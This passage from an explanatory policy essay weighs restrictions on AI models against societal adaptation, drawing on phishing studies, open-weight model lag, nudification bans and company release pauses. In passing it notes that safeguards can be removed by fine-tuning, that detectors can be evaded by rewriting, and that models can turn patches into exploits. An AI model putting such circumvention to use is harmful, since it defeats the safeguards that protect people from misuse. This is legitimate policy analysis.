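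Enforcement has started slowly. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still online on the afternoon the ban took effect. The tenth, which appeared to be offline, was governed by Estonian law. The ten sites had received over 38 million visits worldwide in October, including more than six million from the EU. One day is far too short to judge the ban. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, but they may not deter operators beyond the reach of European authorities. The European Commission has also asked Google, Apple and Meta what they are doing to keep the apps from spreading, so even this first-stage ban depends partly on platforms.

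#### The American approach

The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The law applies whatever software made the image, so it also covers images from models run at home. But someone has to find an image before reporting it, and other people may have copied it by then. The European ban tries to prevent such images from being made, and a law like the American one can still help when that fails.

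### Phishing

Spear phishing uses a message written for a particular target, often in the name of someone the target trusts, whereas ordinary phishing sends the same message to many people. Researching the target and writing the message used to take a lot of work, which limited the number of attacks. AI can do much of that work. Anderljung and Hazell cite a 2018 experiment with SNAP_R, a simple system that wrote phishing tweets tailored to their recipients. It was much faster than a person and persuaded a similar share of recipients to click, though the experiment was small.

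Language models have since become far better at writing. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) tested emails on 101 people. Of those who received a generic phishing email, 12% clicked the link, compared with 54% of those who received one written by human experts and 54% of those who received one that AI researched and wrote without help. With only about 25 people in each group, the experiment could not detect a small difference between AI and the experts. But AI can increase the harm without outperforming experts, because it lets a criminal send many more personalised emails for the same money.

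#### Why the text reveals so little

An email asking a customer to log in and check an invoice may be honest or fraudulent, depending on who sends it and where the link leads. The company whose model wrote the text may know neither. Anderljung and Hazell therefore expect that a model trained to refuse such requests would also fail to help people with legitimate tasks, such as writing marketing emails. Motivated criminals could get around the refusals by fine-tuning a model (training it further on examples of what they want).

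An email provider is in a better position. It can check, for example, whether the sender's address is suspiciously similar to one in the recipient's contacts. It can also use a language model to read the message for signs of fraud.

Such checks work whether a person or an AI wrote the message, so they don't depend on detectors of AI-written text, which were poor in 2023. One from OpenAI recognised 26% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written ones. Even a perfect detector would be of limited use against phishing, because honest people now also write emails with AI, and it would miss every fraudulent email written by a person.

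Anderljung and Hazell still see some role for restrictions, such as logging requests and limiting users who repeatedly produce text suited to phishing. A user's history reveals more than a single request does, but a marketing agency might also produce hundreds of persuasive emails a day, so the company would need to look into such accounts before cutting them off.

#### Whether defences can keep up

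The 95% defence in the calculation above would make a strict filter on the model a poor choice. It is much less certain that email defences are that good against spear phishing. Spam filters benefit from seeing the same message many times, but a personalised email may be unique.

Heiding and colleagues found some reason for optimism when they tested whether language models could identify malicious emails. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, detected well over 90% of them with few false alarms. But the test used a fixed collection of emails, and criminals who face such a detector can rewrite their messages until they pass. In 2023 Anderljung and Hazell left open whether attackers or defenders would gain more from better language models, and these results do not settle the question.

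### Which judgements have held

The judgement on toxins has held up best. Synthesis is still a necessary step whichever model an attacker uses, and screening has proved fixable, although American rules still don't cover private buyers. The preference for better email defences still looks right, because the company behind a model knows no more than before about where an email will go, but it is uncertain how well those defences stop personalised attacks. The judgement on images needs the most revision. Watermarks can help against deception, but they do little for people depicted in fake sexual images, and the case for a filter on the model to prevent that misuse is now stronger than Anderljung and Hazell judged.

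## How long restrictions last, and what adaptation adds

The calculations so far assume that a restriction stays as effective as it was on the first day. But AI capabilities become cheaper and spread to more developers and users, a process called diffusion. The main objection to relying on capability restrictions is that a filter on one company's model prevents less misuse once people can get the same help elsewhere.

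### The falling cost of a fixed capability

In 2023 Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown observed that better algorithms and chips keep reducing the cost of training a model to a given level of performance. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with OpenAI's GPT-3. The computing used to train it in 2020 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3's performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, twenty-nine organisations had trained 56 models using more computing power than GPT-3 required.

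A restriction on a fixed level of capability must therefore cover more and more people to keep working. In the worked example, the strict filter halves the harm from each misuse it catches. If misusers could get nearly the same help from another model, a refusal might remove only 5% of the harm. The filter would then prevent $9,000 of harm instead of $90,000, for the same $10,000 of lost use, and the ratio of harm prevented to lost use would fall from 9 to 0.9. As before, the ratio recovers if legitimate users can switch just as easily, but the net gain is then only $8,000.

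A government could restore the filter's effect by requiring the other model to have one too. It would have to require the same of every later model that reached that level, including models that people run privately. Bernardi and colleagues think that overseeing ever-smaller developers would be difficult and undesirable, and that such rules might someday apply to individual citizens.

### How far behind open-weight models are

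Open-weight models matter most here, because nobody can enforce a filter on them. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) identifies when a publicly available closed model first matched the score of each leading open-weight model on a broad index of capabilities. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from the research organisation Epoch AI, includes a similar comparison. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) compares only hacking ability.

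Two government bodies have also tested GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its results in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* CAISI, which tests models for the US government, named the earlier closed models that GLM-5.2 resembled.

| Source | Ability compared | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|
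| Raschka, December 2026 | Overall | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall | 4 months |
| CAISI, on GLM-5.2 | Overall | 6 months |
| CAISI, on GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The estimates differ because they come from different tests, but all are well under a year. The overall lag has not clearly shrunk. Epoch AI put it at about three months in October 2025, and most of the major releases since 2024 that Raschka lists were two to six months behind when they came out. For hacking, however, AISI found that the lag had changed from the 6 to 10 months it measured through most of 2025.

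Using these models is also cheap. AISI compared Claude Opus 4.5 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model, on tasks that both solved every time, and estimated a cost of $12.50 per task for Claude and 28 cents for DeepSeek. Models that run on a home computer take longer to catch up, but Epoch AI found in August 2025 that even these match the performance of frontier models within a year.

A matching test score doesn't guarantee equal success in a real attack. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about abilities other than hacking. Even so, a filter on a closed model can probably keep a hacking skill from a determined attacker for months, not years.

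### Adaptation

Bernardi and colleagues, including senior author Markus Anderljung, recommend complementing restrictions with adaptation, which means reducing the harm expected from a capability while taking its existence and spread as given. They compare this to climate policy, which tries to cut emissions and also prepares for the warming that happens anyway.

The paper divides the path to harm into five steps: development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact. In its phishing example, a company develops a language model, which becomes available to a criminal, who uses it to send personalised emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer. The initial harm occurs when the criminal gets into the manufacturer's files. The impact comes later, for example when a foreign state buys the files and copies a weapon or learns its weaknesses.

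Measures at the first two steps change which capabilities exist or who can use them. Adaptation covers the other three steps, with a type of measure for each:

- **Avoidance** makes the harmful use harder or more costly. The manufacturer can make its employees' names and contact details harder to find, and the state can make the threat of punishment credible.
- **Defence** makes the emails less likely to succeed. The company can train its staff, install tools that warn of suspicious messages, and let only a few people open the most sensitive files, and only with a colleague's approval.
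- **Remedy** limits the damage after a theft. The company can keep misleading documents among the real ones. Governments can also make it less attractive for people with relevant know-how to work for the foreign state, because documents alone are often not enough to build a weapon.

All these measures work whichever model the criminal used, but they also have drawbacks. For example, the approval rule slows down every employee who needs a sensitive file, so a decision-maker should weigh prevented harm against lost use here as well.

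#### Why restriction is not enough

Bernardi and colleagues give three reasons for not relying on restrictions alone. Restrictions become less feasible as AI capabilities spread, they block beneficial uses along with harmful ones, and safeguards can fail. Some developers release models without safeguards. The French company Mistral did this with some of its models so that users could test their own moderation. Users can cheaply remove safeguards from open-weight models, and closed models can leak or be stolen.

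Recent tests support the point about safeguards. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards don't stop it from helping develop cyberattacks and block fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the US models used for comparison. AISI reports that safeguards barely hindered its own tests of open-weight models.

Adaptation can also fail. Society has to identify a risk, choose a response, carry it out and check whether it works. Bernardi and colleagues call the capacity to do this resilience. They point out that measures against smoking took decades to put in place after people widely understood the harm, and AI is changing much faster.

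### A boundary that moved

The 2023 and 2024 papers classify some of the same measures differently. In 2023, Anderljung and Hazell counted controls on non-AI inputs, such as DNA synthesis screening, as capability restrictions because these controls act at the first stage of the Misuse Chain. In 2024, Bernardi and colleagues classified limiting access to resources that a harmful act requires as avoidance, which is a form of adaptation. They also placed punishment under avoidance because its main benefit is to deter people beforehand, whereas Anderljung and Hazell treated it as part of society's response at the last stage of the chain.

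Part of the dispute is therefore about which measures count as restrictions and which count as adaptation. Supporters of restrictions and people who favor adaptation instead may both want DNA companies to screen their orders. Their substantive disagreement is about controlling access to AI models and to the chips that train and run them. Diffusion threatens those controls far more than it threatens screening.

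### The nonproliferation debate

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue for denying terrorists and other malicious actors access to AI that could help them cause a catastrophe. They propose tracking advanced chips, protecting model weights from theft, and building safeguards into the models.

The case for restrictions is strongest for biological weapons. Some people would try to use them, a single successful attack could kill millions, and society has no reliable way to stop every attempt. If no good defence is available, even a restriction that eventually fails is valuable, because it lowers the risk while it lasts.

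In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner accepts that the danger is real but rejects lasting nonproliferation as the answer. She distinguishes two kinds of policy target. A frontier target concerns whichever systems are the most advanced at the time. Export controls can reduce the number of competitors at the frontier, because training these systems takes huge clusters of chips that only a few organisations can build. A fixed-capability target concerns one particular ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid. Once eight graphics chips are enough for that ability, export controls can't stop someone from putting eight in a basement.

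Preventing terrorist misuse means keeping a fixed level of AI capability out of terrorists' hands. Toner compares this to controlling uranium in an imaginary world where a nuclear bomb needs less and less of it. Inspectors would begin by monitoring a few enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more invasive and less effective.

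#### Restricting to gain time

Toner proposes treating the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability as an "adaptation buffer". During this time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. They can help power and water companies improve their security, build the newest AI capabilities into defensive software, and prepare vaccines and protective equipment.

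Toner supports limited restrictions that lengthen the buffer. Better forecasts lengthen it too, because defenders can start earlier. Developers often have stronger models than they have released, so they could warn others before the public lag begins.

In the worked example, total harm depends heavily on whether defenders use the time a restriction gives them. Suppose the example's figures cover one year, and other models make the strict filter useless after six months. In the first half of the year, the filter reduces the harm from $100,000 to $55,000. If defenders spend those months preparing a measure that removes 80% of later harm, the second half adds $20,000, for a total of $75,000. If they do nothing, the second half adds $100,000, for a total of $155,000.

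Toner admits that the buffer may be too short, or the necessary changes too difficult. A new technique could also make models that are already public much better at hacking, leaving no buffer. And several threats could arrive at once.

#### Focusing on the effects

Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, argues that policymakers have to focus on the effects of misuse. In Rescorla's view, preventing misuse by sophisticated users is impractical because open models are already good enough for many harmful purposes.

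In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor add that nonproliferation can make society more fragile. If a few companies control the technology and their controls fail, the rest of society may be unprepared.

Reducing the number of capable attackers is still a gain, as Anderljung and Hazell pointed out about toxins, and Rescorla's claim is limited to sophisticated users. Suppose sophisticated users cause 60% of the harm in the worked example and get around the strict filter completely. The filter still prevents $36,000 of harm by less capable users, and its ratio is 3.6. The ratio falls below 1 only if less capable users cause less than about 11% of the harm. But as open-weight models become easier to use, more people will be able to switch to them.

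Restrictions are weak, but focusing on effects instead is also difficult. Rescorla says that much malicious AI-generated content cannot be reliably detected, and that AI currently favours attackers over defenders in cybersecurity.

### Google's head start for defenders

Google gave cybersecurity defenders early access to a new model, Gemini 4 Argon. *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders* (Riley, 2026) reported the launch on 30 September 2026. Google planned to give vetted defenders a version without its usual guardrails against hacking, according to *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (Zorz, 2026). Google said it was strengthening its safeguards before the wider release.

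That release came on 13 October, when Google opened the model to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). The defenders' head start had lasted 13 days. Google also extended its programme for defenders to hundreds more partners (*Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model*, 2026). A version with fewer refusals can still give those partners an advantage over the general public.

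Thirteen days is very little time to repair the world's software. If open-weight models need another six or seven months to match Argon at hacking, they will do so around April or May 2027. Until then, the buffer depends mostly on the guardrails in the public version, and it ended on 13 October for anyone who can get around them.

### Anthropic's pause

Anthropic has gone further by holding back new models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were not yet good enough (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). He made the pause conditional on improving them and gave no end date. The company had also limited its own employees' use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring.

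Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reported on 3 December that Anthropic was separately delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve alignment and the security of its model weights. Its current models remained available.

The release pause is a temporary restriction whose stated purpose is to allow time to build a better one. It helps society adapt only if people outside Anthropic learn what the unreleased models can do and prepare for it. Anthropic has given outside evaluators access similar to its employees', which could provide some warning. If a competitor releases an equally capable model during the pause, it will prevent much less misuse.

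Amodei also wants rules that would bind other companies. One option, which Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, is to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds unless safety and security also improve. If the thresholds stayed fixed, this would be a fixed-capability target. It might affect only a few companies at first, but it would affect many more as costs fell. Toner's objection isn't decisive, though, because Toner limits the argument for adaptation buffers to misuse, and Amodei is also worried about losing control of AI.

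### Whether defenders used the time

There is some evidence that defenders are using their early access. Google says Argon found a critical flaw, missed by earlier frontier models, that exposed sensitive personal information in software used by hospitals worldwide. But Zorz notes that Google didn't name the software or say whether anyone had fixed the flaw. The security company Wiz is also using Argon to scan critical public infrastructure and fix serious weaknesses for free.

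The wider evidence is mixed. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of critical software flaws disclosed in October, which some people called "Black October". Lambert's best guess is that more people and money are now going into repairs. Lambert takes reports of overworked emergency teams as a sign that the system is working, but they could also mean that the system is close to its limit. Disclosures of flaws don't show how many users have installed the fixes.

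The delay before users receive a security fix matters because the published fix can also help attackers. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) found in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that an open-weight model could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update. Finding flaws sooner is therefore not enough if fixes reach users slowly.

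A clearer success comes from biology, where DNA companies improved their screening before the study of redesigned proteins came out. That buffer depended on a small group keeping a secret, which is impossible once a capability is public.

Governments have moved more slowly. Toner wrote in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens. The new US rules on buying synthetic DNA will take full effect more than two years later.
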